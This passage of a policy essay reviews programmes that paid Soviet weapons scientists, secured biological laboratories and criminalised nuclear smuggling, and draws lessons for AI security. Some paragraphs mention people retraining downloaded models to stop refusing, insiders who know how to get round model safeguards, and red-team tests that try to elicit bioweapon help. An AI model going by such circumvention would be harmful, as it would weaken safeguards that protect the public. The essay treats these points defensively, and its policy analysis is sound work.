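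Public evidence of approaches by Iran is patchier. Iran Times' *IAEA Says Iran Tinkers with Bomb* mentions news stories about Iranian scientists emailing Russian nuclear scientists to invite them to lecture in Tehran. Foreigners could also go to Russia to learn, which Parrish and Robinson (2000) call "brain drain through training". In July 1998 the Russian government closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg on national security grounds.

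### Twenty dollars a day

In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow. The United States, Canada, Sweden and Ukraine agreed on a similar centre in Kyiv a year later. Both paid weapons scientists to do civilian research without leaving their institutes.

A team wrote a proposal, for instance on cancer drugs or reactor safety. Its own government had to approve it and certify which members had weapons expertise. The centre then sent the proposal to the donors. In Washington, officials from the State, Defense and Energy departments checked whether the research might have a military use. They turned down a proposal for a rocket to launch several satellites because it could also have launched several warheads. They also recommended rejecting any team in which fewer than half the scientists were senior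 weapons specialists.

The centres paid the scientists tax-free, into their personal bank accounts. A senior scientist received $20 to $22 a day, while the average worker earned about $4 a day in Russia and $2 in Ukraine. Their institute could receive up to 10 per cent of a project's cost for overheads such as heating.

About 6,500 senior scientists, between 9 and 22 per cent of the estimated total, worked on American-funded projects in 2000. Three-quarters of them worked on the projects for four and a half months or less. Even so, 90 working days at $21 a day came to $1,890, nearly twice what an average Russian earned in a year of 250 working days. But GAO points out that auditors had no right to ask what the scientists did with the rest of their time. Four biological institutes under Russia's defence ministry never submitted a proposal, so the donors could not reach some of the people who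 worried them most.

According to ISTC's *Fact Sheets*, by the end of 2017 the Moscow centre had paid more than 76,000 scientists $569.4 million in research grants, an average of about $7,500 each. The recipients outnumbered even the highest estimate of senior weapons scientists because project teams also included junior staff and people who had never worked on weapons.

The United States also ran programmes meant to find scientists permanent civilian work. The Energy Department's Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention, which began in 1994, paired institutes with American companies that shared the cost of developing a product. Starting in 1998, its Nuclear Cities Initiative tried to create jobs in the closed towns where Russia designed and built nuclear weapons, but GAO found Western businesses reluctant to invest there. The Pentagon tried to convert weapons factories and gave the contracts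 to the lowest bidders, some of whom had no experience of Russia. The political scientist Sharon Weiner writes in the Arms Control Association's *Retooling Efforts to Stop the Proliferation of WMD Expertise* that, as a result, Russian institutes that had expected high-technology work got partners that made cheap consumer goods. One scientist compared this to asking Los Alamos to produce baby diapers.

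### Did the grants change minds?

Deborah Ball, an analyst at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, and the sociologist Theodore Gerber surveyed just over 600 physicists, chemists and biologists at twenty Russian institutes. *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005) reports that a fifth would consider working in a "rogue" state.

Ball gave more detail in a lecture at the Wilson Center in December 2004. Half of the respondents had received Western grants, 12 per cent had applied without success and 38 per cent had never applied. Overall, 21 per cent would consider moving to a country such as Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea to work in their field. The share was 12 per cent among those who had received a Western grant and 25 per cent among the rest. (Two equal groups with those shares would average 18.5 per cent, so the overall figure may reflect some weighting of the answers.)

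Chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 13 percentage points. With about 300 people in each group, the margin of error is roughly 6 points either way, or somewhat more because colleagues at one institute tend to think alike. A more serious doubt is whether the grants caused the gap. Scientists who win Western grants may be more capable or have better contacts abroad, and so have less reason to consider working for Iran.

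Scientists with Western grants were less willing to go than those with only Russian grants, which suggests that being good enough to win a grant is not the whole explanation. Comparing grant winners with rejected applicants would be a fairer test, since both groups wanted the money. But only about 70 people in the survey had applied and been rejected, which is too few to detect anything but a large difference.

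If the grants caused the whole gap, every 100 grants made 13 scientists unwilling to leave. The Moscow centre's grants averaged $7,500, so dissuading one scientist cost about $58,000. That seems cheap compared with the cost of an extra nuclear weapons programme, though most of those scientists would presumably never have received an offer.

The survey asked about moving to another country and working in one's field, which might or might not mean working on weapons. It did not ask about terrorist groups, so it measured something rather different from the danger donors had in mind. Russia's atomic energy ministry refused access to its institutes, so the sample left out the people who designed nuclear weapons there. The State Department's science centre programme, which had a stake in the results, funded the survey. Respondents who had done weapons research were neither more nor less willing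 to go than the others, though they had more weapons knowledge to sell.

### Who received the money

The best-known criticism of these programmes concerns the Energy Department's Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention, which made some of its payments through the science centres. By April 2007, the department said, it had supported more than 16,770 scientists, engineers and technicians. GAO found complete payment records for 97 projects with 6,453 participants. Of these, 3,472, or 54 per cent, had claimed no experience with weapons of mass destruction. They received $10.1 million of the $25.1 million the projects paid out.

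Some participants may have had weapons experience that they did not declare. The Russian and Ukrainian governments disliked questions about it, and staff at one American laboratory insisted that the participants in a project had been told not to discuss weapons work. But secrecy does not explain the 972 people in the records who were born in 1970 or later and were too young to have contributed much to Soviet weapons. The lists of participants also changed after Washington had approved them, and one project that proposed 27 participants eventually paid 152.

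Ten of the 22 institutes that GAO interviewed said the money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists who might otherwise have emigrated to the West. The United States was therefore helping weapons institutes renew their staff, even though young scientists who moved to the West would have posed no danger. Officials at Livermore defended supporting younger scientists by arguing that weapons expertise passes from one generation to the next. The argument has some merit, since a retiring designer can train a successor, but it would justify paying the institutes indefinitely.

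The department also measured success by long-term jobs created in private companies, of which it counted 2,790. Nearly a third were part-time, and the department had not checked the numbers that companies and institutes reported. One institute had reported 350 jobs but could account for no more than 160. A project on thorium reactor fuel had supposedly created 510 jobs, but when GAO asked, no more than 12 people were still working on anything connected with it.

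By 2007 the original emergency had passed at many institutes. Officials at 14 of the 22 institutes said that salaries arrived regularly and there was little danger of staff leaving for countries of concern. One Ukrainian institute had a new marble foyer and a collection of fine art. The State Department had begun to "graduate" institutes that could pay their staff and attract other funds, but the Energy Department was still running 35 projects at 17 institutes that had graduated. The Energy Department agreed with most of GAO's recommendations but rejected the main one, to reassess whether the programme was needed.

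Weiner thinks the programmes drifted because they counted how many scientists they had "engaged". Officials could report another one to Congress after paying for a short research project, which was easier than finding a physicist a permanent job outside the weapons complex. The programmes engaged tens of thousands of scientists but created at most a few thousand jobs. The easiest scientists to engage were young, employable and likely to stay at their institutes anyway.

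### One expert in Tehran

Vyacheslav Danilenko is the clearest public case of a Soviet weapons specialist whose knowledge reached another country's nuclear programme, although he disputes that description. He worked at Chelyabinsk-70 for almost thirty years. The Iran Primer reports that he left in 1989 or 1991 and founded a company in Kyiv that made nanodiamonds, which form when explosives detonate in a closed chamber. By the mid-1990s he was in financial trouble.

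In an annex to a November 2011 report, the UN-linked nuclear inspectorate set out its concerns about possible Iranian weapons work (IAEA, 2011). It described an unnamed "foreign expert" who said he had lectured in Iran on the physics of explosions from about 1996 to 2002. Press reports identified him as Danilenko. According to the Arms Control Association, the inspectors had "strong indications" that the expert helped Iran develop a system for setting off high explosives at many points at once. In one type of nuclear bomb, explosives around the core have to fire almost simultaneously to squeeze it evenly.

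Danilenko told RFE/RL that he understood "absolutely nothing in nuclear physics" and had never been a nuclear scientist. He did not deny that his old work was highly classified or that he had lectured to Iranians. Gorwitz, in *Vyacheslav Danilenko Background Research and Proliferation Concerns*, cites published papers as evidence that he had worked on inward-moving explosions and ways to measure them, both of which mattered to Soviet bombs. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Iran needed help with the explosion, and a person can know how to shape one without knowing any nuclear physics.

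The science centres were meant for unpaid institute employees who might emigrate, and Danilenko's case doesn't fit that description very well. He already had the kind of commercial job that the American programmes were trying to create, but the business failed. He was also able to teach what he knew without emigrating for good.

### Russia leaves the Moscow centre

President Medvedev signed a decree in August 2010 confirming that Russia would withdraw from the agreement that established the centre. That year the centre still awarded $25.5 million to more than 11,000 scientists, and 342 of its 448 continuing projects were in Russia, according to NTI's *International Science and Technology Center (ISTC)*. The donors persuaded Russia to let the existing projects finish. The Moscow office closed in July 2015, and the headquarters moved to Astana, Kazakhstan. The centre now runs training and security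 projects from there, some as far away as southern Africa.

Russia no longer needed the money, and WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation’s Greatest Advocates* links Russia's withdrawal to the declining political influence of its scientists, previously the main supporters of such cooperation. People in the West disagreed about the aid's value. One critic told the Lincoln Daily News (2011) that the aid had supported weapons institutes and so had probably undone whatever good it did. The centre's director credited it with building a civilian research community almost from scratch in a country where 85 per cent of scientists had worked in military laboratories.

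### Skill that nobody writes down

Donors worried about people as well as documents because much of what a weapons scientist knows is tacit knowledge, meaning skill that is acquired by practice and cannot be fully put into words. In Danilenko's field, for example, a published paper can describe how to lay optical fibres around an explosive charge to record when the shock wave arrives at each point. It is much harder to write down how to tell a faulty detonator from a faulty fibre when the record looks wrong, though someone who has seen a hundred such records may know at a glance.

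Tacit knowledge has slowed the spread of weapons because teaching it usually takes as long as an apprenticeship. Danilenko's lectures went on for about six years. A bomb also requires several such skills, which different people hold, so a program that recruits one expert may then discover that it needs another. Aum Shinrikyo had money and textbooks but lacked a bacteriologist with the necessary hands-on skill.

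An article summarised by CISAC, Stanford's centre for international security, argues that governments seeking nuclear weapons and missiles relied on more experienced suppliers such as Pakistan for the same reason. It concludes that the best way to break up such networks is to put pressure on the few suppliers at the centre. This advice is about states, but it applies just as well to a private supplier like A. Q. Khan's network.

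The importance of tacit knowledge is also an argument against the science centres' rule of giving priority to senior scientists, since the person who machines the part or tends the fermenter is often a technician. Retired staff have the same skills and a smaller income than those still working.

### Would paying AI specialists help?

If the grants worked, it was because $21 a day was five times the average Russian wage. Researchers at the leading AI companies already earn many times the average wage, and if one company lets them go, others will compete to hire them. A government that wanted to influence them with money would be bidding against some of the richest companies in the world.

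Terrorists also probably do not need people who can train leading models. That work takes tacit skill, such as noticing early that a run on tens of thousands of chips has started to go wrong, but the skill is valuable only to an organisation with thousands of chips. A group that has downloaded a model and wants to run it on one server, or train it to stop refusing requests, can follow published methods with the help of a competent programmer. There are millions of competent programmers, far too many for a government programme to employ.

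A larger difference is that AI models increasingly supply the expertise themselves. Danilenko could lecture in only one place at a time, but any number of groups can consult copies of the same model at once. Donors could top up a scientist's salary, which has no equivalent for a model. Russia's institutes at least knew who their experts were, whereas nobody has a list of who is learning from a model once it is on the internet.

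This weakens the protection that tacit knowledge gave more for some tasks than for others. Someone using a model in a laboratory still has to practise, and Hendrycks and colleagues propose trials with amateurs that would measure how much practice the model's advice saves. Hacking has hardly any manual work to learn (Epoch AI's Firefox test involved no apprenticeship), and the model can carry out the attack itself.

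Two groups are therefore probably the most worth watching, ahead of AI researchers in general: the few people who can access the weights of an unreleased model or know how to get round its safeguards, and the microbiologists who could fill in what a model leaves out. For the microbiologists, the old science centre approach still makes sense wherever laboratories cannot pay their staff.

As of 2026, there is no publicly known case of a terrorist group hiring a researcher from a leading AI developer. No one seems to have repeated Ball and Gerber's survey with AI staff, asking which employers they would refuse and what would change their minds. Such a survey would cost little, and companies could not plead state secrecy as Russia's atomic ministry did. Until then, claims about how tempted AI staff are by such employers are guesswork.

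### Who might still be recruited

AI company staff who lose their jobs are the nearest equivalent to the Russian weapons scientists of 1992. The company has a great advantage over the donors of that time because it can tell from its access records what each person worked on. It can end someone's access on the day they leave, and pay the few with dangerous knowledge to stay out of risky work until that knowledge is out of date. If open-weight models catch up within a year, a year's pay should cover most of that period. For 200 people at $300,000 each, this would cost $60 million.

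A company could easily abuse such payments to keep its former staff away from every competitor, which has nothing to do with terrorism. A government that required or subsidised the arrangement should therefore restrict only work for employers it has good reason to fear. It should also learn from GAO and base payments on the access records rather than on how many people the company says it has helped.

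Money will not dissuade an employee who wants to leak a model on principle. Some of these employees believe their company is hiding a danger, and a protected channel to a regulator gives them a better option than publishing the evidence themselves. A channel will not deter someone who believes all models should be public, so the company has to rely on rules such as two-person approval for access to the weights.

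Vetting can help, but only if it covers few employees. Suppose that five of a company's 5,000 employees would leak a model, and that a background check identifies four of them while wrongly flagging 2 per cent of everyone else. The company would have 104 suspects, 100 of them innocent. If it checked only the 200 people who can reach the weights, it would have about four false alarms and could investigate each one properly. It would have to repeat the check, because people's debts and convictions change after they are hired.

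If researchers in countries under sanctions cannot work for foreign companies or rent advanced chips, their own government or its armed forces may be the only employer left. This mainly helps states gain expertise, but a state programme can later leak to others, as Pakistan's did through Khan. Visas are the obvious remedy, since a specialist who has settled in a friendly country can find respectable work. The science centres did something similar on a small scale when they paid for weapons scientists to attend conferences abroad, and the Russians in Ball and Gerber's survey generally welcomed the contact with foreign colleagues.

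The usual objection to visas is that some applicants will be spies. A host country can answer much of this objection by restricting what newcomers may handle instead of refusing them entry. Rejecting applicants by nationality would leave them with fewer employers to choose from.

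## Biological threat reduction and the Global Partnership

The science centres gave Soviet microbiologists a reason to stay in their laboratories, but those laboratories still held pathogens that were hard to guard. According to GAO's *Biological Weapons* (2000), a thief could carry a starter culture of dried anthrax spores in a sealed plastic vial the size of a thumbnail, and an X-ray machine would not detect it.

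Biology is the older case most similar to AI. A culture can grow into any quantity, much as a model's weights can be copied thousands of times. Nearly all the work is dual-use, meaning it has both peaceful and military uses. The equipment that makes a vaccine can also make a weapon, and research on treating an infection may help someone cause one. Much of the danger also comes from what people know, which physical security can't contain. Unlike a file, though, a culture needs suitable storage and someone who knows how to grow it.

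### A weapons programme disguised as a drug company

The Soviet Union signed the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention in 1972 and then set up Biopreparat, nominally a civilian drug and biotechnology enterprise. Its former deputy chief told GAO that by the late 1980s the biological weapons complex had about 50 institutes and 60,000 staff. The complex made weapons from smallpox, anthrax, plague and other diseases. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

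The disguise worked because many of the buildings really could have made medicines, and because the convention has no inspectors.

GAO's staff visited six of the institutes in December 1999. One of them, Vector in Siberia, kept more than 15,000 strains of virus and one of the world's two authorised stocks of smallpox. The annual budget of another, at Obolensk near Moscow, had fallen from about $25 million in 1991 to $2.5 million. Many senior scientists earned $40 to $80 a month. Officials at three of the six institutes said that countries suspected of seeking weapons had approached them about questionable research. They said they had refused because they had promised the United States, in return for aid, to avoid such work.

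### Dismantling, guarding and building

The Pentagon's Biological Threat Reduction Program, a branch of Nunn–Lugar, began by dismantling production plants. At Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, it spent $4 million stripping the world's largest anthrax factory of its equipment. The institute then asked for up to $10 million more to destroy the factory completely. According to the National Research Council's *The Biological Threat Reduction Program of the Department of Defense* (2007), the programme also destroyed 150 tons of buried anthrax agent on Vozrozhdeniye Island in the Aral Sea and dismantled a plant in Georgia that could have produced animal viruses.

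The programme also tried to protect the collections that remained. Fences, sensors and cameras at Vector and Obolensk cost roughly $1 million to $1.5 million per site. In other former Soviet republics, the programme moved dangerous strains from scattered laboratories into a few secure ones. It also built central reference laboratories, which store a country's most dangerous strains and diagnose suspicious diseases. Georgia named the one in Tbilisi after Senator Lugar. Smaller stations around each country report outbreaks to the centre, and the programme trained their staff in diagnosis, safe handling and security.

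The programme soon began spending more on security and disease detection than on dismantling. In 2007 security and disease detection received about $49 million of its $71 million, and dismantling only $0.5 million, according to the National Research Council. The programme had cost more than $430 million over ten years.

The Council's committee thought the money was well spent but criticised how the programme was run. The Americans had designed the disease-reporting network with little consultation and then had to persuade governments to join. Governments were willing while the United States paid, but the committee asked who would pay afterwards. It also objected to moving every strain of certain pathogens to a central store, because local laboratories need live cultures for diagnosis and research. A country that gives up its cultures may take longer to recognise an outbreak, whereas Kazakhstan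 lost nothing it needed when Project Sapphire removed its uranium.

American auditors have had trouble tracing the money. In May 2026 the Department of War Inspector General's *Audit of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's Management of Grants* (2026) found that the agency had mismanaged 54 of the 62 grants examined, worth $191.6 million. The sample covered all kinds of grants, not just biological ones. Required reports were missing, late (one by 467 days) or had no recorded arrival date. The agency's filing was partly at fault, since several recipients could show they had sent the "missing" reports on time. An earlier inspector general's review could not determine how much the Pentagon had spent on pathogen research abroad, because the Pentagon had not tracked the funding in enough detail (Washington Examiner's *Pentagon does not know how much money went to Chinese labs*).

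### Does the aid spread the skills it is meant to contain?

GAO warned in 2000 that American money might sustain Russia's weapons complex. Grants let Russian institutes maintain their best scientists' skills, and Russia could spend what it saved on institutes the Americans were not allowed to enter. Biopreparat's former deputy chief believed that its leaders tolerated foreign funding because it sustained institutes they could not afford to keep going themselves.

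The American agencies relied on the science centre's project reviews, direct payments and audits. For the most sensitive research, they also wanted American scientists working in the same laboratories. Each would cost about $250,000 a year, and together they might have used up half the Pentagon's budget for joint research. Officials conceded that none of this would stop a scientist from later using the same skills at one of Russia's closed military institutes, but they argued that leaving the institutes to find other customers would be more dangerous.

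By 2000 the United States had also gained some access to more than 30 of the roughly 50 non-military institutes, and the Pentagon told Congress it had "high confidence" that Vector and Obolensk were not doing weapons work. The Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons* notes that the visits revealed a larger Soviet complex than most analysts had expected. Officials said the aid had kept Iran and others away from at least 15 institutes, but their evidence was classified.

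In Russia the aid could preserve dangerous skills but hardly introduce them, since American officials thought Soviet weapons scientists were at least 20 years ahead of their own. The objection is stronger for a new laboratory in a country that never ran a weapons programme, because training there creates new skills. The risk depends largely on what the training covers. Learning to identify anthrax in a sick cow is very different from learning to produce it by the ton, and a donor can favour diagnostic tests that do not require growing the organism.

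Each new laboratory still adds people who can reach dangerous material. The researcher whom investigators blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters worked inside the American biodefence system. The same system has also shipped live anthrax by accident, and GAO's *Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2018) follows up the army investigation, which led to 35 recommendations. A donor should therefore have to show that a country needs a new laboratory to detect disease and that an existing one could not do the job.

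### Russia's complaints about Ukraine and Georgia

Russia has accused the American-funded laboratories in Ukraine and Georgia of developing biological weapons. In June 2022, after invading Ukraine, it used the formal procedures of the Biological Weapons Convention to request a consultative meeting of the member states, only the second in the convention's history, according to UNODA. At the meeting in September, Russia presented its questions, Ukraine and the United States replied, and the members reached no consensus (Lentzos, in *Biological weapon disarmament and non-proliferation*).

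In October Russia became the first country to use the convention's procedure for complaining to the Security Council. The Council considered Russia's draft resolution in November but did not adopt it.

Russia failed to persuade other governments that laboratories in and around Ukraine were doing weapons work, but no neutral inspectors examined the laboratories. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Battle Rattle* (2025) treats the claims as misinformation and disinformation. The claims were easy to make because a laboratory that stores anthrax for diagnosis has some of the same equipment as one that stores it for a weapon, the Pentagon had funded the laboratories, and the Soviet Union itself had hidden a weapons programme behind civilian research.

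The best reply to such a charge is openness. Scientists in the programme published in international journals and shared their databases with foreign colleagues. Good records matter as well, but the 2026 audit also found that the agency had not sent the final technical report to the Pentagon's research archive for any of the 11 completed grants in its sample. Agency officials did not know they were required to send these reports.

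A laboratory that tests AI models would face the same suspicion. To find out whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, testers have to try to get that help, and a hostile government could describe the tests as weapons research. The host country could reduce this suspicion by putting a health or science ministry in charge and inviting foreign observers from the start.

At a conference in December 2022, the convention's members set up a working group on compliance, verification and other issues, but could not agree on a final declaration. Russia also left the Eastern European group of states at the conference and formed a new regional group with itself as the only member.

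### Twenty billion dollars from the G8

By 2002 the United States was spending about $1 billion a year on threat reduction, and Congress wanted other rich countries to pay more. At a summit in Kananaskis, Canada, that June, the leaders of the G8 (2002) launched the Global Partnership and promised to raise up to $20 billion over ten years, half of it from the United States. Projects would begin in Russia, and the priorities were destroying chemical weapons, scrapping old nuclear submarines, disposing of fissile material and employing former weapons scientists. One of the founding principles was to keep stocks of dangerous pathogens to a minimum.

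The leaders also agreed on rules for projects. Donors would have much the same access, tax exemption and liability protection as under Nunn–Lugar. Each project would have milestones, and donors could suspend work if the recipient missed them.

Global Partnership members had spent $21 billion by 2012, according to *The G8 Global Partnership* (Akbulut, 2013), but some fell far short of their pledges. By 2010, Italy had spent $140 million of the $1 billion it pledged, and France had spent $135 million of about $750 million. Russia had pledged $2 billion but planned to spend more than $5.6 billion on chemical weapons and submarines in its own country. Akbulut assumes that this extra Russian money made up for the shortfall. If so, Russia, the main recipient, paid more than a quarter of the total. The American half required little or no new money, because the United States could count programmes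 it was already running.

Flournoy (2005) complained three years after the launch that too few projects dealt with the central aim of keeping weapons from terrorists. Destroying chemical weapons and scrapping submarines had progressed well, but these were Russia's priorities, and a rusting submarine is mostly an environmental danger. The lesson for an AI fund is that recipients will steer money towards what they already want, such as faster computers, unless donors agree beforehand which dangers it should address.

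A country that wanted to help in Russia normally had to negotiate its own legal agreement, which was hardly worthwhile for a small contribution. Akbulut describes how small donors "piggy-backed" on larger donors' projects instead. The Czech Republic, for example, gave about $150,000 for electrical equipment at the Shchuchye chemical weapons destruction plant.

In 2008 the Global Partnership's members agreed to work worldwide, and in 2011 they extended it beyond its original ten years. When the other members suspended Russia from the G8 in March 2014 over Crimea, the Partnership continued without it. CSIS's *From the G8 to the G7* attributes the Partnership's survival to the spread of projects and funding to other countries.

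### The Partnership in 2026

The Partnership has no large central budget. Members and the organisations that carry out projects post information on a secure website, and officials match each proposal with a government willing to pay for it or supply experts. The full working group meets twice a year, and four smaller groups coordinate the details, according to the Global Partnership's *How We Work*.

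*France Announces Priorities for Global Partnership* (Davenport, 2026) reports that the 31 members ran 344 projects in 158 countries in 2025. Nearly half concerned nuclear and radiological security, and more than 100 dealt with biological threats, many of them in Africa and Asia. Canada, for instance, had earlier helped start a bachelor's degree in biosafety and biosecurity in Kenya. Such work is needed because biological measures scored lowest of the three weapon types in the 2022 review of Resolution 1540.

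France took over the presidency in January 2026 and set out to strengthen the Partnership's management, recruit new members and publicize its work (Global Partnership (2026)). It also had to respond to the Partnership's first independent evaluation, which Chatham House finished in February. Chatham House concluded that the Partnership had played a decisive part in reducing the risks it was set up to address, and that losing it would leave a dangerous gap. It also found that some members hardly take part, a few countries provide most of the money and leadership, and outsiders see the Partnership as a Western body, according to the Global Partnership's summary.

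The praise deserves some skepticism. Chatham House's *Evaluation of the Global Partnership* discloses that two members, Canada and Britain, paid for the study. The evaluators looked closely at only 13 projects or groups of projects out of thousands, and mainly studied how the Partnership works rather than what each project achieved.

### First steps on AI

In June 2025 Canada brought weapons experts and technology companies together at Wilton Park, a British conference centre. Wilton Park's *The Good, the Bad, and the Actionable* (2025) says that governments had long recognised the threats from new technologies but had done little about them. Large AI companies had built safeguards into their models, while smaller start-ups were often unaware of the danger. Many governments in poorer countries were not part of the discussion.

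Canada's presidency of the Global Partnership ended with a strategy and action plan covering AI, 3D printing, drones and gene editing. The Partnership's *Innovation for Mitigating Proliferation & Countering Threats of WMD* describes an 18-month pilot, planned from spring 2026, to carry them forward. Participants are to agree on a common vocabulary with technology companies, work through scenarios to identify the main risks, and design trial projects in short bursts.

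The pilot is at least as much about using AI to detect weapons as about keeping AI from terrorists, and its published description includes nothing on guarding chips or model weights. It is also slow for work on AI, since eighteen months is more than four times the average lag between closed and open-weight models in early 2026. The pilot's advantage is that the members already have rules, contacts and a habit of funding each other's projects, which a new AI fund would need years to develop.

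### When the dangerous knowledge is a file

Biologists have tried to control dangerous knowledge by agreeing on how to handle it. Before the US government funds experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous, health officials review some of the proposals. GAO argued in 2026 that telling the public more about these reviews would increase trust. Officials can explain how they reached a decision without publishing the method that worried them.

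AI testers could follow a similar norm. Someone who gets a model to produce usable advice on a biological weapon would give the developer the full exchange and tell the public only that the safeguards had failed. The experts at Wilton Park wanted specialists to look for such weaknesses in controlled tests, rather than volunteers at "hackathons", open events for finding software flaws. But the norm works only if the developer can still fix the model. Once the weights are public, the developer can improve only the next version, so the testing has to come before release.

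Vetted access is the second biosecurity practice that can be applied to AI. Laboratories check who may handle anthrax, and AI developers can likewise reserve their most detailed biological help for verified researchers. Once a comparable model is available to download, people can get that help without being vetted. Vetting can then move to the physical steps, because someone who knows how to grow a pathogen still has to obtain it. Culture collections and companies that make DNA to order can check their customers' identities and refuse to sell. Hacking has no such physical step, so vetting loses nearly all its value there once a capable model's weights are available to download.

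Pooled funding for poorer countries is the part of the model best suited to AI, provided that donors spend it on defence. A reference laboratory can recognise an unusual outbreak whether the attacker learned from a Soviet scientist, a textbook or a downloaded model. Basic protection is also inexpensive. At the prices paid for Vector and Obolensk around 2000, securing 100 laboratories would have cost $100 million to $150 million, less than 1 per cent of the Kananaskis pledge. A small donor could contribute through a larger country's project, as the Czechs did at Shchuchye, and pay for one laboratory's locks and alarms.

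The same fund could help countries that host data centres to train customs officers and inspectors, though this would protect only chips and weights that are still under control. In either case, running costs are harder to fund, because donors like to open new buildings. If a laboratory cannot afford electricity for its freezers or salaries for its staff five years after it opens, its dangerous pathogens are left with nobody looking after them.

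## Making theft and misuse a crime everywhere: the nuclear terrorism conventions

Resolution 1540 requires every state to outlaw private dealings in nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but it does not specify who must try someone suspected of committing the crime in one country and found in another. Three nuclear agreements do: the 1980 Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, its 2005 Amendment, and the 2005 International Convention for the Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism.

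Each government that joins one of the nuclear terrorism conventions promises to make the listed offences crimes under its own law, and its own courts then apply that law.

### What each agreement makes a crime

The 1980 convention's rules on guarding material apply only to international transport, but its criminal rules also cover civil material in domestic use or storage, according to the text in the NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Security* (2026). Members must punish theft, robbery, embezzlement and fraud involving nuclear material, as well as threats, attempts and taking part. The theft has to be intentional, but the thief need not want to hurt anyone, so a worker who steals uranium to sell it also commits the crime. Unauthorised possession is a crime only if it causes, or is likely to cause, death, serious injury or substantial damage. That clause might therefore not cover someone who buys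 stolen plutonium and stores it safely.

The two main offences the Amendment adds are moving nuclear material across a border without authority and sabotaging a nuclear site. Sabotage is an offence only if the person intends to cause serious harm through radiation or knows that such harm is likely. The Amendment also obliges states to protect civil nuclear material and sites on their own territory, following twelve principles that include having an independent regulator and several layers of defence. It does not apply to military material.

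The nuclear terrorism convention covers more material but has a stricter intent requirement. It applies to any dangerous radioactive material, including the kind that hospitals use, and has no exemption for material stolen from military stocks. But possession is a crime only if the person intends to cause death, serious injury or substantial damage. Using the material, or damaging a nuclear site in a way that risks a release, is a crime if the person has one of those intentions or aims to coerce someone. A smuggler who only wants money does not commit the main offence, but knowingly helping a group that plans an attack is an offence. UNODC's *Criminalization Requirements and Other Relevant Provisions* (2023) notes that most of the convention applies only to cases with a cross-border element.

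| | 1980 convention | 2005 Amendment | Nuclear terrorism convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1987 | 2016 | 2007 |
| Covers | Civil nuclear material | Civil nuclear material and sites | Dangerous radioactive material, devices and nuclear sites |
| Typical offences | Theft, fraud | Smuggling, sabotage | Possession or use in order to cause harm |
| Must the offender intend harm? | Not for theft | Not for smuggling; a saboteur must intend serious harm or know it is likely | Yes, or intend to coerce someone by using the material |
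| Parties in 2026 | 165 | 138 | 127 |

Officials gave these membership figures at a 2026 event recorded in the United Nations' *Promoting the universalization and effective implementation of the International Convention*. Iran and North Korea have joined none of the three. OECD-NEA's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* lists Israel and Pakistan as members, but OECD-NEA's *International Convention for the Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism* does not. Egypt has signed the nuclear terrorism convention without ratifying it. Malaysia, where A. Q. Khan's network had centrifuge parts made, is on neither list.

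A study presented at the UN event found that the obstacles to joining the nuclear terrorism convention are mostly practical, because many officials have barely heard of it. This explanation is plausible for small states, seven of which have joined since 2023 with help from the UN's crime office, but less convincing for Israel or Pakistan, whose diplomats know the subject well.

The Amendment took nearly eleven years to enter into force because two-thirds of the 1980 convention's members had to accept it. The Nuclear Security Summits pushed many of them to do so.

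### Extradite or prosecute

Each agreement requires a state to be able to try its own nationals and anyone who commits an offence on its territory, ships or aircraft. The nuclear terrorism convention also lets a state claim jurisdiction if the victims are its nationals, the target is one of its embassies or the attackers are trying to coerce it.

Suppose a Brazilian steals plutonium in France and police find the thief in Kenya. The crime has nothing to do with Kenya, but Kenya must either extradite the suspect or put the case before its own prosecutors, "without exception whatsoever". This duty to extradite or prosecute is meant to prevent suspects from escaping prosecution by fleeing to another country.

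The duty to extradite or prosecute is weaker than it sounds, because a state that doesn't extradite a suspect only has to submit the case to its prosecutors. They can drop it for lack of evidence, as they could with any other grave crime. The Amendment and the nuclear terrorism convention forbid states to refuse extradition merely because the crime was political. But a state may still refuse if it has substantial grounds to think the real purpose is to punish someone for their race, religion, nationality or opinions (NTI, 2021).

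The best-known test of such a duty came under a similar treaty on attacks against aircraft. After Britain and the United States charged two Libyans with the 1988 Lockerbie bombing, which killed 270 people, Libya said the treaty let it try the suspects itself. The two countries did not trust Libya to try men they regarded as its agents. The Security Council imposed sanctions under Chapter VII in 1992, and Libya handed the two men over in 1999. The treaty was not enough when the state holding the suspects was itself suspected of involvement. A similar treaty on AI would not be enough either if a government sheltered a thief who had stolen model weights on its behalf.

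### Nuclear smuggling in practice

The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps a database of incidents in which nuclear or other radioactive material escapes official control. States reported 236 incidents in 2025, up from 147 in 2024, but the Agency attributes the rise to late reports of older incidents (ANS, 2026). Only 34 of the 145 participating states reported any incidents.

There were 4,626 recorded incidents from 1993 to 2025, and Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) reports that 359 of them, nearly 8 per cent, were probably connected with trafficking or malicious use. For 2024, IAEA (2025) counted three such incidents and 21 whose purpose was unclear. Many of the rest involve items such as old industrial radiation sources thrown away with scrap metal.

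Thieves took or tried to take radioactive material 730 times, almost 55 per cent of them during authorised transport. NEI Magazine reports that the material is still missing in more than 59 per cent of the transport cases. That is roughly 240 thefts. Few if any of the thieves would have been after material for a bomb.

The Agency's figures count incidents, not convictions, so the evidence on prosecutions has to come from individual cases. In 2006 Georgian police arrested a Russian trader, Oleg Khintsagov, with about 80 grams of highly enriched uranium, and a court sentenced him to about eight years. In 2010 two Armenians brought 18 grams into Georgia by train and received 13 and 14 years. A Moldovan court gave a middleman five years after an arrest in 2011. These amounts are small, and Khintsagov's 80 grams was about 0.3 per cent of the quantity from which someone might make a first bomb.

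In all three cases the buyers were undercover police or informants. This may mean that real buyers are rare, or that police seldom find out about sales to them.

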